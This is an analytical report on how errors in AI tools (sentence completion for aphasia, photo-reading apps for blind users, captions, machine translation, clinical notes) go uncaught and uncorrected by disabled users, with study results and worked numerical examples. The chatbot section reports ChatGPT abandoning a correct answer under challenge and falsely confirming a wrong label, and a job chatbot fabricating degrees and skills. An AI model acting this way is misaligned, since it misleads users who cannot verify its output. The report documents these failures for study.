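Suppose a woman with aphasia wants to tell her daughter that her doctor has taken her off her tablets. She manages to say "tablets", "stop", "doctor" and "Monday", and the app offers these sentences:

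1. I will stop my tablets when I see the doctor on Monday.
2. The doctor told me on Monday to stop my tablets.
3. Can I stop my tablets before I see the doctor on Monday?

She means the second sentence. If she picks the first, her daughter may remind her to keep taking tablets that the doctor has told her to stop. All three sentences are grammatical and contain all four of her words, so she cannot identify the right one by checking for those words. Mao and colleagues' prototype lets users choose in advance to state a fact, which would rule out the third sentence but not the first.

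Offering a choice can make things worse for someone who reads only key words. Suppose the app lists the most likely sentence first, and that, to use invented numbers, the first is right 60% of the time, the second 15% and the third 5%. In the remaining 20% of cases, none is right. A careful reader sends the right sentence 80% of the time and otherwise rejects the whole list. Someone who can't tell the sentences apart and picks at random sends the right one (60 + 15 + 5)/3, or about 27%, of the time. If they always picked the first, they would be right 60% of the time. Having the sentences read aloud could help, but only if the user understands speech well enough to hear the difference.

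### How accurate the completions are

*Reconstructing impaired language using generative AI for people with aphasia* (Adikari, Alahakoon and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of this approach. The researchers took 1,982 utterances from AphasiaBank interviews with 180 people about their strokes and recovery. They replaced each word that annotators had already marked as wrong with a placeholder. They then gave GPT-4o examples of each type of error and up to six earlier utterances from the conversation, and had it write the complete sentence.

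The paper reports an accuracy of 80%, which does not mean that 80% of the sentences were right. It is an average similarity score. Software represents the meaning of each sentence as a list of numbers, or vector, and compares the model's sentence A with the reference sentence B:

similarity = (A · B) / (‖A‖ × ‖B‖)

The formula multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the results, and divides the total by the lengths of both vectors. The score is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Sentences on the same subject tend to score highly even when they have opposite meanings, as some of Adikari and colleagues' examples show.

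| Reference | Word hidden from the model | Model's sentence | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| I feel tired now | tired | I feel fine now | 0.89 |
| I don't feel good | good | I feel good | 0.88 |
| He kicked the ball again | kicked | He hit the ball again | 0.87 |

The harmless paraphrase gets the lowest score of the three. If a patient's message to a nurse changed from "tired" to "fine", the error would be serious, but the message would still count as 89% accurate. The scores may not be exact, because the paper also gives 0.92 to a sentence identical to its reference, which should score 1.

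Average similarity was lowest for global aphasia (0.75), about 0.82 for both Wernicke's and Broca's, and highest for conduction aphasia (0.89). People with global aphasia are also likely to have the most trouble checking the result, so the pattern in this report's title appears here too, at least between groups. The score is too crude for the size of the difference to mean much.

Real use would be harder than this test because the model worked from human transcripts in which somebody had already located the errors, whereas an app would have to rely on a speech recogniser and find the errors itself. Adikari and colleagues also had two speech pathologists rate 40 of the sentences. The raters' average scores for preserving the meaning were 4.2 and 3.9 out of 5, but they agreed only modestly on individual sentences. No one with aphasia judged the output, so the study did not test whether users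 would catch the bad candidates.

Anyone running such a test also needs to know what the speaker meant, which is difficult with archived recordings. In *Enhancing Aphasia Speech Interpretation using Small Language Models (SLMs)*, Al-Tamimi, Radford and colleagues (2025) had six models interpret 30 answers from AphasiaBank. Five experts picked the interpretation they thought most accurate, and the researchers used it as the correct answer when testing ten smaller models.

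In one of these recordings, a speaker recalls hearing and understanding the doctors on the morning of a stroke, but being unable to do things. The sentence used as the correct answer adds that the doctors were discussing the speaker's condition, which is plausible but which the speaker never said. A smaller model that left this detail out could score lower for being more faithful. If experts can accept a fluent addition like this, a user with reading difficulties could too, though the user, unlike the experts, knows what really happened.

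### What happened when people with aphasia tried it

The same project led to an app called R-SPEAK. The full app is designed to transcribe the user's speech, offer interpretations to choose from or edit, and read the chosen one aloud. In *Development and Qualitative Evaluation of R-Speak*, Al-Tamimi, Andrews and colleagues (2026) tried a web prototype with four people with mild or moderate aphasia and one carer. The participants answered eight questions about booking a holiday and saw the app's version of each answer on screen. The researchers also showed the prototype to six clinicians.

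The people with aphasia gave the app an average of 75 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, and the researchers count anything over 70 as acceptable. They found it easy to use but said that its accuracy was sometimes poor. The study did not measure how many of the app's errors they noticed. The participants also had help during the test, which the researchers say may have made their feedback too favourable.

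Both groups saw that checking could be a problem. Three of the four people with aphasia reported difficulty reading, and one of them pointed out that some people would be unable to read the text at all. A speech therapist said that users must be able to "self-monitor the output and say whether it's right or wrong". Another doubted that the app would work for people with jargon aphasia, because their speech would give the model so little usable information. Suggested changes included reading the answer aloud, bolding key words and showing pictures instead of text. Bolding key words would make reading easier, but in the message about the tablets it would draw attention to the words that all three candidates share.

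Al-Tamimi and colleagues later compared 12 small models that could run faster, using another language model to score how faithful each was to what the speaker had said. The best, with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), scored 0.87 out of 1, while one with half a billion scored 0.57. A faster app would make conversation easier, but if the developer gets that speed by using too small a model, the user will have more inventions to catch.

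Mao and colleagues' study comes closest to showing users catching wrong sentences. Eight people with aphasia tried prototypes built on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. One woman wanted to ask a colleague about buying a ticket and entered "employee", "date" and "theater". The suggestions, which included "Is the employee scheduled to work at the theater today?", frustrated her because they were so far from what she meant. A man said "I go to London for to eat", and a prototype for recording memories produced a summary about celebrating Eid there, which he called "weird". He had rated his reading at "some phrases", so a person with limited reading can still catch an error this large.

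These examples can't give a detection rate, because they include only errors that somebody noticed. The researchers recorded what participants said about trust, usefulness and whether they had reached their goals, but did not count the wrong sentences that participants accepted. Counting them is difficult when people write their own messages, because only they know what they meant. Researchers could instead give participants a picture to describe and include some lists in which every candidate is wrong.

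Without such a test, a user's approval is hard to interpret. Another participant, a man with severe aphasia, described a visit in fragments about a statue of Mary, candles and praying. The prototype turned them into a tidy paragraph that placed the visit at Notre Dame University and called it memorable. He was pleased and said, "Now it's nice." He may have mentioned the university elsewhere, and the paragraph may have been correct. But he rated his reading ability as "some phrases", so he might have been just as pleased with a paragraph that named the wrong place.

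## Checking an output without access to what it describes

People with aphasia may be unable to check a sentence because they cannot fully read or understand it. A blind person who asks a phone what is in a tin understands the answer but cannot see the label to check it. Deaf people reading captions cannot hear the speech, and a doctor who gives a patient a machine translation often cannot read the patient's language.

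### Photographs that models misread

Many blind people identify products with vision-language models, which are language models that also accept images. Someone who can't see the screen can't easily tell whether a label is sharp or even in the picture. In *It's trained by non-disabled people*, Garg, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 1,859 photos of household products taken by blind people. Sighted researchers could identify the product in every photo. A caption counted as correct only if it got the product, brand and variety right, so "beans" wasn't enough for a can of light red kidney beans.

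| Model | Errors on clear photos | Errors with one fault | Errors with several faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.5% | 17.2% | 30.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.3% | 21.3% | 33.1% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 13.9% | 44.3% | 63.9% |
| Molmo 72B | 13.2% | 51.7% | 72.2% |

The main faults were blur, rotation and poor framing. GPT-4.1's error rate on the flawed photos was 25.1%, about 17 times its rate on clear ones. Such faults are common. In the collection that Garg and colleagues drew on, 5,432 of the readable photos with text had a clear fault and 2,599 had none. Newer models may read blurred labels better, and the strict scoring counts a missing flavour as an error. But a missing or wrong variety can matter a great deal. One survey respondent had canned pears identified as peaches, to which the respondent's husband is very allergic.

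Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, studied how 20 blind or low-vision people used an app built on GPT-4o in everyday life for two weeks in late 2024. The app first described each photo in a sentence, and 92% of these descriptions contained no errors. But of the 549 follow-up questions that could be answered from the photo, it got 22.2% wrong or partly wrong. When people asked it to read text, the error rate was 34.6%. Some of these errors were in cooking times or medicine doses.

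Participants nevertheless rated their trust at 3.76 out of 5 on average, and gave one of the two lowest ratings in only 26 of 446 completed diary entries. Low ratings typically came after someone had acted on an answer or asked a sighted person. One man asked the app whether his cheese had blue mould and got the answer no, but a friend could see the mould. These ratings suggest that participants noticed few of the app's errors, but the study did not count the errors they noticed.

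### How many errors blind users catch

In *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors*, Hong and Kacorri (2024) measured whether users could detect an app's errors. They gave 12 blind and low-vision people 15 packaged foods and drinks and an app that named each product from a photo. The app returned "Don't know" when its confidence was low, so participants judged only answers given with fairly high confidence. Participants went through the products twice, each time saying whether the app's answer was right and how certain they were.

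The app was wrong about 24% of the time, and participants noticed 49% of the errors on average. They were certain or very certain in 84% of the cases where they accepted a wrong answer and 90% of the cases where they accepted a right one, so their confidence was almost no help in distinguishing the two. They did not improve with practice, catching 51% of errors in the first round and 46% in the second. Even so, eight of the 12 participants disagreed that errors were hard to identify.

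The products included Coke and Diet Coke and two flavours of the same sparkling water, which feel alike in the hand. Detection would probably be better for packages that feel very different, and worse for pictures on social media, which people can't check by touch. Detection also varied widely between people, with a standard deviation of 32 percentage points.

AI systems fail more often for blind users than for sighted ones, and blind users are less able to detect the failures. Both happen because not being able to see makes it harder to take a clear photo, which raises e, and harder to check the answer against the object, which lowers d.

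The data show no sign of the same pattern among blind users themselves. Multiplying the 24% error rate by the 51% of errors missed gives about 12%. Participants missed an average of 3.67 errors in 30 trials, which is also about 12%. The negative covariance described in the opening section would have made the observed rate higher than the product. With only 12 participants, this is weak evidence.

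### Comparing nine descriptions of one image

In *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025), Chen, Iyer and Pavel tested whether people could find more errors by comparing several descriptions. They chose nine difficult images, including blurry photos, charts and pictures that raised questions of taste. For each image, they collected nine descriptions, three each from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

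Each of the 15 blind or low-vision participants was given three images with a single description, three with a list of all nine descriptions, and three with a merged version. To make the merged version, another model grouped matching statements and joined conflicting ones, as in "the chair is red, pink, or magenta". By default, the merged version showed how many descriptions supported each option. A short summary listed agreements, disagreements and details that only some of the models mentioned. Participants had up to four minutes per image to point out anything false, speculative or a matter of opinion.

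| What participants flagged | One description | List of nine | Merged version |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statements | 7 | 42 | 63 |
| Guesses the image could not confirm | 11 | 27 | 28 |
| Opinions | 1 | 12 | 13 |
| Sound statements, flagged by mistake | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Irrelevant comments | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 24 | 101 | 118 |

The paper's main result is that people identified 4.9 times as many unreliable claims (118 versus 24), but these totals include mistaken flags. The number of false statements they flagged rose ninefold, from 7 to 63. The share of flags that were mistaken fell from 21% to 11%, so participants were not simply doubting everything.

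These counts leave out the errors that participants missed, so they are not detection rates. Nine descriptions of a difficult image also contain more false statements than one, so participants may have found more errors partly because there were more to find. And participants knew they were looking for errors, while people using an app to make dinner usually aren't looking for any.

Comparing descriptions changed how people looked for errors. When they saw only one description, they most often flagged something because it lacked detail. One participant judged a description of a chart very reliable because it avoided words like "perhaps", although that chart was among the images whose descriptions had the most factual errors. With the merged version, 112 of the 118 flags were based on a disagreement between descriptions.

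A person who can't see an image can still notice when two statements about it conflict, which means at least one is wrong. Comparing answers works best when correct ones agree and wrong ones vary. Suppose (with invented numbers) that three models each misread a medicine dose 20% of the time, independently of one another. When the first model is wrong, the other two are both wrong only 4% of the time, so at least 96% of its errors produce a disagreement. But when the first model is right, at least one of the others is wrong 36% of the time. Out of 100 doses, disagreement would flag at least 19 of the first model's 20 wrong readings and about 29 of its 80 correct ones. The user would know which doses to check again but still wouldn't know which reading was correct.

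Real models' errors are not independent. If glare makes a 3 look like an 8 in ten of those photos, all three models may read an 8, and comparing their answers won't reveal the error. Garg and colleagues found that all four of their models did much worse on flawed photos, and that none could identify a blurred, sideways box of the cough medicine Mucinex. Models that fail on the same photo don't necessarily give the same wrong answer, so this doesn't show how many errors a comparison would miss.

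Comparing descriptions also can't reveal something that all of them leave out, such as a warning on a label. In *Beyond Being Accurate* (Kim, Oskiper and colleagues, 2026), ten blind or low-vision people asked questions about digital 3D models and rebuilt them in clay. The answers gave participants a good general impression of the models but not enough detail to specify changes, partly because participants did not know which features to ask about. Missing information was also the most frequent problem in Garg and colleagues' survey.

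Participants' trust in the descriptions fell as they saw more disagreement. On a seven-point scale, they rated reliability at 5.78 with one description, 4.76 with the list and 3.93 with the merged version. Because they rated each description as a whole, the scores don't show whether trust in the correct statements fell too. But participants flagged 13 correct statements in the merged version, which suggests that it did, at least for some statements. One participant doubted a correct detail about Romania on a map because only some of the models had mentioned it. Lower trust was reasonable for these images, which were chosen to be difficult. The study had no easy images, so it doesn't show whether the same display would make people doubt good descriptions.

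### What skilled checkers do

Blind people have many ways of checking an app's answer. For *Misfitting With AI* (2024), Alharbi, Lor and colleagues interviewed 26 blind people who regularly used visual assistance apps. One could tell beans from corn by shaking the can. Another heard an app describe a package as possibly ice pops, felt it, and knew it was corn on the cob. A school employee had an app read the extension number on an office phone, then tested the number by calling it and reached the school counsellor. The same person doubted an app's report of a vending machine in the staff room until a colleague confirmed it.

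People also retake photos. When Hong and Kacorri's app returned "Don't know", participants usually turned the product to show another side, which was a sensible response that none of them had learned from machine learning training. Others try a second app, but the two can disagree. One of Alharbi and colleagues' participants photographed a room and got "clock" from one app and "hat" from another.

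These interviews are good evidence of skill, but they mostly describe errors that people caught. Hong and Kacorri's participants used similar methods with the products in their hands and still missed about half of the errors. Checking an answer depends on having something to compare it with. *The Perceptual Gap* (2026) points out that touch, hearing or smell can confirm some parts of a description, while colours and background details may be impossible to verify. Knowledge can also help, as when one participant in *More Than Just Access* (2026) caught a measurement error because he already knew the subject.

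Newer models may make some of these skills less useful. Several of Alharbi and colleagues' participants mentally corrected misread text, such as "Heetos" for Cheetos. If a model instead writes the name of a different real product, there is no misspelling to notice. One participant caught an app inventing bottles behind a bar, but only because they knew the bar well enough to know which brands it didn't sell.

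*Say It My Way* (2026) found that blind participants checked an AI tool's reading of text less often than its descriptions or the object locations it gave, because they generally trusted text that matched their expectations. But the app in the diary study made the most errors when reading text. Matching expectations is also a poor test for numbers, since a dose of 100 mg may sound as plausible as one of 200 mg. For medicine labels, though, participants preferred to ask a sighted person or compare several tools.

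All this takes time. Nearly half of the 86 people in Garg and colleagues' survey needed two to four minutes to get the information they wanted about a product, and another fifth needed five to nine. Most had to take two or three photos. More than half said they rarely or never checked the result with a sighted person, and doing so may also mean giving up some privacy. *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can* (2026) notes that most ways of checking require another person, another device or another trip. Asking the same chatbot if it is sure takes less effort but is a poor check, since some chatbots change their answers when challenged.

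Not checking is often a reasonable choice. Suppose a check takes three minutes and always catches an error if there is one. At GPT-4.1's error rate on clear photos, a user would spend 200 minutes on checks for every error found, compared with 12 minutes on flawed photos. People could save time by checking only the answers based on flawed photos, but they often can't tell which those are. Only six of the people Garg and colleagues surveyed were very or extremely confident of knowing why a photo wasn't good enough. In *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026), participants often blamed their own camera work when an app made a minor mistake, even though the model might have been at fault.

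### Captions without the sound

Deaf viewers get the same captions as hearing viewers, with the same errors, so the claim in this report's title does not strictly hold for them. They may still catch fewer of those errors, because a hearing viewer can compare the words with the sound.

*Empowering the Deaf and Hard of Hearing Community* (2024) notes that even small errors can seriously affect understanding for people who rely on captions alone. Someone with partial hearing may notice that a word doesn't fit what they heard. A deaf viewer has to rely on context, the speaker's lips and anything else on the screen. These are usually enough to correct "two" to "too", but may not show that "fifteen" should have been "fifty".

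Studies of captions tend not to measure whether viewers can detect errors. In *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025), 25 deaf and hard-of-hearing people watched a video with captions at several levels of accuracy and rated how understandable the captions were. But a caption with the wrong number in it can still be understandable. To measure detection, researchers could pause a video and ask deaf and hearing viewers which words in the captions they think are wrong.

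Captions can also mark words the speech recogniser was unsure about. *How Users Experience Closed Captions on Live Television* (2024) cites evidence that hard-of-hearing people were more receptive to this than deaf people, some of whom reacted negatively. One possible reason is that someone with partial hearing can listen more closely for a marked word, whereas a deaf viewer learns only that it may be wrong.

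### Translations into a language the user cannot read

*Beyond General Purpose Machine Translation* (2022) points out that most people use machine translation because they don't know one of the two languages well. A patient who reads only Chinese can tell whether translated instructions are fluent, but not whether they match the doctor's English. The doctor, who knows what the instructions should say, can't read the Chinese. *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (2025) adds that users often don't understand how translation systems fail.

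A common check on a translation is back-translation, in which software translates the text back into the original language. The second translation can introduce a new error, or hide one in the first by substituting the likely intended meaning.

Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, tested this check with 65 physicians who knew no Chinese. The physicians read 28 sentences from emergency department discharge instructions and decided whether to give a patient Google's Chinese translation of each. They first decided without help. Then 35 of them saw a back-translation, and the other 30 saw an automatic label indicating whether the translation had kept all, most or only some of the meaning. Bilingual physicians had already judged each translation's accuracy and risk.

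Back-translation exposed dangerous errors better than the labels did. For a sentence telling the patient to take two antibiotics, 94% of the physicians who saw a back-translation withheld the faulty Chinese version, compared with 53% of those who saw the label. For a sentence about surgeons draining a knee, the figures were 91% and 37%. The labels were often wrong. Nine of the 28 translations carried a moderate or greater risk, but the software gave only two its strongest warning and labeled another two as having kept the full meaning.

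The labels did better than back-translation on the study's overall score, which rewards confident correct decisions and penalises confident wrong ones. Guessing would score about 0 and a perfect result 100. The labels raised the average from 11.2 to 19.6, while back-translation barely changed it, from 7.9 to 8.6. Physicians made better decisions about sound translations when they had labels, and about faulty ones when they had back-translations.

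For medicine instructions, handing over a dangerous translation is usually worse than rejecting a good one, which favours back-translation. But the researchers deliberately included many faulty sentences. In an earlier study they cite, 8% of Google's Chinese translations of discharge instructions and 2% of its Spanish ones risked significant harm. Ordinary use would involve many more sound translations, so needless rejections would be a bigger problem than in the experiment. The gap between Chinese and Spanish also shows that the error rate depends on the language, so speakers of some languages get more errors, whether or not they can check the translations.

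Other tests of back-translation have been less encouraging. Zouhar, Novák and colleagues (2021), in *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality*, had people write English messages for translation into Czech and Estonian. Seeing a back-translation made them more confident but did not improve the translations. The results may differ partly because the physicians in Mehandru and colleagues' study only had to reject a bad translation, while Zouhar and colleagues' participants had to find wording that the software would translate better.

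*Should I Share this Translation?* (2025) compared four kinds of help for people who spoke only English. Back-translation led to better decisions than highlighting suspected errors did, and a table of questions and answers for comparing the original with the translation also worked well. Highlights and written explanations from a language model changed more decisions, but they also more often led people to change a correct decision to a wrong one. Automatic warnings can therefore do harm when users follow them but can't judge whether they are right.

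None of these experiments involved asylum claims, but an applicant whose statement is machine-translated into English is in much the same position as the physicians, because they know what the original says but can't read the translation. A back-translation might reveal a wrong date before someone mistakes it for a contradiction in the applicant's story. But the applicant would have to be able to read the back-translation, and someone would have to offer it before the statement went on file.

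## Getting an error corrected: complaints, records and legal rights

An asylum applicant who spots a wrong date in a translated statement still has to get somebody to change it. Correcting a text message may take a few taps. Once an error is in the records of a hospital, employer or government office, the person who noticed it usually has to say what is wrong, find out whom to tell, convince that person, and persist until somebody makes the change. Let s, f, b and p be the shares of people who manage each of these steps, counting only those who managed the ones before. The correction rate from the opening section is then

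c = s × f × b × p

With invented numbers, c is about 66% if 90% of people manage each step, and 24% if 70% do. Moderate difficulty at every step can therefore lower c as much as severe difficulty at one.

### What each step costs

Reporting an error can require the same ability that the disorder affects. The woman in Mao and colleagues' study who said "Monday" when she meant "Wednesday" could make the same slip when asking for a correction. Someone with dysarthria may know what the record should contain but have to explain it by phone, possibly to an automated line that uses speech recognition. *Discrimination and Other Barriers to Accessing Health Care* reports that some patients with intellectual disability found telephone systems difficult, and that carers had trouble raising their concerns within a ten-minute appointment. Articulate carers who knew the patient's condition well usually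 had better experiences.

*Learning from complaints in healthcare*, a review of research and policy, reports that a substantial share of aggrieved patients do not complain because they expect little from the process, or do not know where to go or what their rights are. Illness and difficulty with reading also make complaining harder. Software adds to the difficulty, because a patient may not know whether to approach the clinic, the company that sells the transcription product or the developer of the underlying model. The patient may not even know that software wrote the note.

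*Customer Healthcare Complaints in Brazil Are Seldom about Medical Errors* cites an estimate that people express dissatisfaction only if they expect it to be worth the effort. By that reasoning, a person complains when the chance of success multiplied by the value of the correction outweighs the time and energy required. A communication disorder increases the effort, because every call or letter takes longer, and lowers the chance of success if listeners misunderstand. Giving up after several failed attempts, as some people with aphasia do, can therefore be reasonable.

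*Australian Hospital Experiences of People Living with Deafblindness or Dual Sensory Impairment* reports that all the deafblind people questioned had experienced poor care or communication in hospital, but the complaint rate was only 6%. Patients in general rarely complain either. In an Israeli study described in the Brazilian paper, 25% of participants reported a cause for complaint and fewer than 10% filed one. If both percentages refer to all participants, up to four in ten of those with a cause complained, far more than among the deafblind patients. The two studies differ too much in country and method to measure the gap reliably.

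### Being believed

A complaint may fail because the hearer is prejudiced and gives the speaker less credibility than they deserve. The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls this testimonial injustice, in a chapter of that name in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007). The term does not cover honest misunderstandings. Applied to disfluent speech, it covers a listener who takes pauses or repeated sounds as signs that the speaker is confused, unintelligent or lying.

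*Social and Cognitive Impressions of Adults Who Do and Do Not Stutter* reports two experiments in which people listened to recordings of strangers reading aloud and rated those who stuttered as less intelligent, less likeable and more anxious. The speakers were reading, so what they chose to say cannot explain the ratings. The effect remained when the researchers removed questions that might have hinted at a speech disorder.

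Those listeners were judging ability, not truthfulness. *Eyewitness testimony by individuals who stammer* reviews more relevant evidence on how credible witnesses seem. People often rate witnesses who pause and hesitate as less credible than fluent ones. They also often rate witnesses with developmental language disorder or intellectual disability as less credible, even when these witnesses remember events accurately. The paper notes that no earlier research had tested how jurors see people who stammer.

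The prejudice is not inevitable. *CARE Model of Treatment for stuttering* describes experiments in which untrained observers gave higher ratings to a presenter who stuttered often but communicated well than to a fluent presenter who communicated badly. This is encouraging for people who stutter, but it may help people with aphasia less, because their disorder also affects the other skills that make someone a good communicator.

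*Epistemic Injustice in Utterance Interpretation* examines how prejudice can also affect what a hearer takes a speaker to mean. A receptionist who expects a caller with slurred speech to be confused may treat "that's not my dose" as a sign of confusion and never look at the record. Some people cannot put an objection into words. *Epistemic Injustice in Late-Stage Dementia* argues that testimonial injustice can be non-verbal. If so, a nurse who ignores a patient shaking her head at a sentence on a screen may be committing it. A woman interviewed for *Barriers to the Implementation of the Health and Rehabilitation Articles*, a South African study, said people assume that "because I can't speak I've got nothing to say".

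Doubting a patient's objection is not always unjust. *Patients, clinicians and open notes* accepts that clinicians need reliable generalisations, and someone with aphasia may sometimes say the wrong day. But the speech that makes a clinician doubt the patient's objection should also make the clinician doubt a machine's transcript of that patient. Bayes' rule shows how much these judgements matter. Suppose a patient objects to 80% of the wrong entries in her notes and 4% of the correct ones, but a prejudiced clinician believes she objects to 20% of the correct ones. The table uses these invented numbers to give the probability that an entry she objects to is wrong.

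| Assumed share of correct entries she objects to | If 10% of entries are wrong | If 30% of entries are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 4% (true) | 69% | 90% |
| 20% (prejudiced) | 31% | 63% |

Prejudice is enough to make the clinician side with the record in the left-hand column, but in the right-hand column even a prejudiced clinician should side with the patient. A clinician who knows that a recogniser makes many errors on a patient's speech therefore has good reason to take her objections more seriously. A clinician who does not know this may take them less seriously. Moura (2024) argues in *To Regulate Artificial Intelligence Effectively, We Need to Confront Ableism* that people readily treat fluent machine text as intelligent but are suspicious of the words of people who use communication aids.

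### Chatbots that give way or make things up

A chatbot user can object to an error in the next message, without having to find a complaints office, but the chatbot may accept the objection whether or not it is right. *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance* (Chang, Natalie and colleagues, 2025) studied eight blind or low-vision people using ChatGPT with a live camera. One blind woman held up two bottles of ruby grapefruit spray, and ChatGPT named the scent correctly. When she asked whether it was sure the scent wasn't peppermint citrus, ChatGPT changed its answer to peppermint citrus, told her the label said so, and apologised for its original answer.

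She had done what a careful user should do, and it left her with a wrong answer and a false confirmation. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a chatbot reads 80 of 100 labels correctly and drops its answer half the time when a user suggests another, whether or not the first was right. If the user challenges every answer, the chatbot drops 40 correct ones. Even if it corrects every wrong answer it drops, only 50 of the 100 end up correct. A neutral request to read the label again would at least not suggest a wrong answer. Chang and colleagues print just one conversation of this kind, from a 2025 version of ChatGPT, so it doesn't show how often the failure happens.

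Other attempts at correction failed because ChatGPT kept responding as if the user could see. When a participant asked for the ingredients printed on two spice bottles, it listed what such products usually contain. When she pressed it to check the label, it guessed again and asked whether she could read the label herself. Several participants told it that they were blind, but this rarely helped. ChatGPT agreed to tell another participant when it saw the main label on a bottle, but it said nothing as he turned the bottle all the way round.

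Hall, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Human-AI Misalignment in LLM-Based Job-Seeking Support for Neurodivergent Users*, studied a career chatbot built on GPT-4. They analysed 348 chats from 271 users of Mentra, an employment platform for neurodivergent people (those with conditions such as autism or ADHD), and interviewed 15 neurodivergent people. Although the chatbot had access to users' work histories and skills, it credited one user with a bachelor's degree in graphic design and skills that the user did not have. It also filled applications with phrases such as "thrives in fast-paced environments", though many of these users avoid such workplaces.

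Only people who understood how chatbots work could steer one with explicit instructions. Many interviewees lacked the confidence to correct the chatbot, and some took its mistakes as a sign of their own shortcomings.

Other applicants probably get just as many fabricated claims as Mentra's users. *Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring* (2026) tested AI-tailored applications without selecting for neurodivergent applicants and found at least one unsupported claim in 58 of 60 outputs, with an average of 6.8 per output. If Mentra's users are worse off, it is more likely because they correct fewer fabrications than because they get more of them. An employer who discovers a false degree will blame the applicant whose name is on the letter.

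Users cannot always switch to a better product. Participants in *AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals* (2026) found that AI tools often produced generic or misleading CVs. One participant searched for jobs only on LinkedIn because a rival site was less accessible.

### One wrong word in a medical note

A woman with Broca's aphasia might tell a new doctor, "Can't have penicillin. Rash." If the clinic's speech recogniser misses the end of the first word, it gets one word in four wrong and writes "Can have penicillin. Rash." A language model might then turn the transcript into a note that reads "Tolerates penicillin. Reports a rash." The note omits her allergy and makes the rash, which was her evidence for it, look like a new symptom.

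The doctor has the best chance of catching the error because they heard the patient and can read the note. But they may not review the note until the end of the day, and nothing about it looks odd. Anyone with access to the recording can check the note against it, but if the clinic has deleted the recording, the only evidence of what the patient said is her memory and the doctor's.

The patient may never see the note. *Patients, clinicians and open notes* treats withholding such notes from patients as an epistemic injustice, because it denies them knowledge about their own care. Even if she sees the note, she might miss the error if she reads only key words, since "penicillin" and "rash" are both there. Her husband could catch it if he knows about the allergy and she lets him read the note.

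A pharmacist or nurse may notice that the note conflicts with an older record that lists the allergy. If no such record exists, a later doctor has no reason to doubt the note and may prescribe the drug, and the error could then go unnoticed until the patient is treated for a reaction.

People with communication disabilities also have more medical notes that could contain such an error. According to *Striving Toward Equity in Health Care for People With Communication Disabilities*, 62.7% of Americans with combined speech, language and voice disabilities have at least two chronic conditions, compared with 24.5% of people without a communication disability.

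### Counting the harms that became public

*Toward a taxonomy of negative outcomes from the use of AI-driven systems* (Venkatasubramanian, Hardie and Ranalli, 2025) found 79 incidents that had harmed disabled people among more than 17,700 entries in eight public databases of AI incidents and lawsuits.

| Kind of harm | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Denying vital resources | 37 | Arbitrary models for allocating Medicaid support |
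| False accusations of serious offences | 14 | Exam software that flagged autistic students' movements as cheating |
| Violating privacy | 7 | A social network that revealed a psychiatrist's patients to one another |
| Suppressing voices | 6 | Whisper inventing violent text during pauses in speech |
| Providing skewed content | 5 | A chatbot that showed self-harm themes to an autistic teenager |
| Causing distress, including physical harm | 5 | A self-driving bus that hit a visually impaired athlete |
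| Fostering prejudice | 4 | A filter that rated statements about disability as more toxic |
| Impersonating disabled people | 4 | Fake images used for fraud |
| Limiting access | 2 | Delivery robots that blocked wheelchair users |

The counts add up to 84, presumably because some incidents belong in more than one category. Despite the publicity, nobody changed the system after 22 of the 79 incidents, and in another 20 the outcome was unclear.

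The number 79 cannot be used to estimate how often AI harms disabled people. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) explains that two of the main databases rely mostly on news and trade media. A harm appears in them only if somebody notices it, connects it to an AI system and brings it to the attention of a journalist or researcher. People are likely to notice losing benefits or being accused of cheating, but they can easily overlook a missing word in a transcript, so the databases leave out most of the less noticeable errors that this report covers.

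Entries also vary in how much harm they represent. The bus hit one person, while a model that allocates Medicaid support can affect thousands. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) argues that AI harms are so underreported that even a database that overcounts some incidents probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm.

### US law on patients with disabilities

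The Americans with Disabilities Act, section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act and section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act together require nearly all US hospitals and clinics to communicate as effectively with disabled patients as with anyone else. They must provide any aids or services this requires, unless doing so would be an undue burden or fundamentally change what they offer. Guidance from the US Department of Justice suggests that someone with a speech disability may need a person trained to recognise unclear speech and repeat it clearly, or may only need more time.

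This duty applies before harm occurs. A clinic that relies on a recogniser that garbles a patient's answers may well be breaching it, even if nobody complains. It is less clear whether the duty covers the penicillin note, because the doctor and patient may have understood each other before the software made the error.

A 2024 regulation under section 1557 also forbids discrimination through tools that support clinical decisions. Since May 2025, health providers have had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. This duty is preventive too, but it fits speech recognition poorly, because a recogniser takes in sound and can do badly on aphasic speech without any information about disability.

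The same regulation has a stronger safeguard for translation. A qualified human translator must review a machine translation when the text is critical to a patient's rights or care, when accuracy is essential, or when the original is complex or technical. The Chinese versions of discharge instructions that Mehandru and colleagues tested, produced by Google, would need such a review. The review protects patients who don't know that anything is wrong. The regulation does not require a similar review of a machine transcript of a patient with aphasia.

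Changing an existing record depends on the patient. Under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, patients can ask a provider to amend their records, and the provider normally has 60 days to respond. The provider can require a written request with a reason. If it agrees to the change, it must also inform anyone it knows has the wrong information and might rely on it. It can refuse if it considers the record accurate and complete, and the patient may then add a written statement of disagreement. For the woman with the penicillin allergy, every stage of the patient's part requires the skill that her stroke damaged, although a personal representative can act for her.

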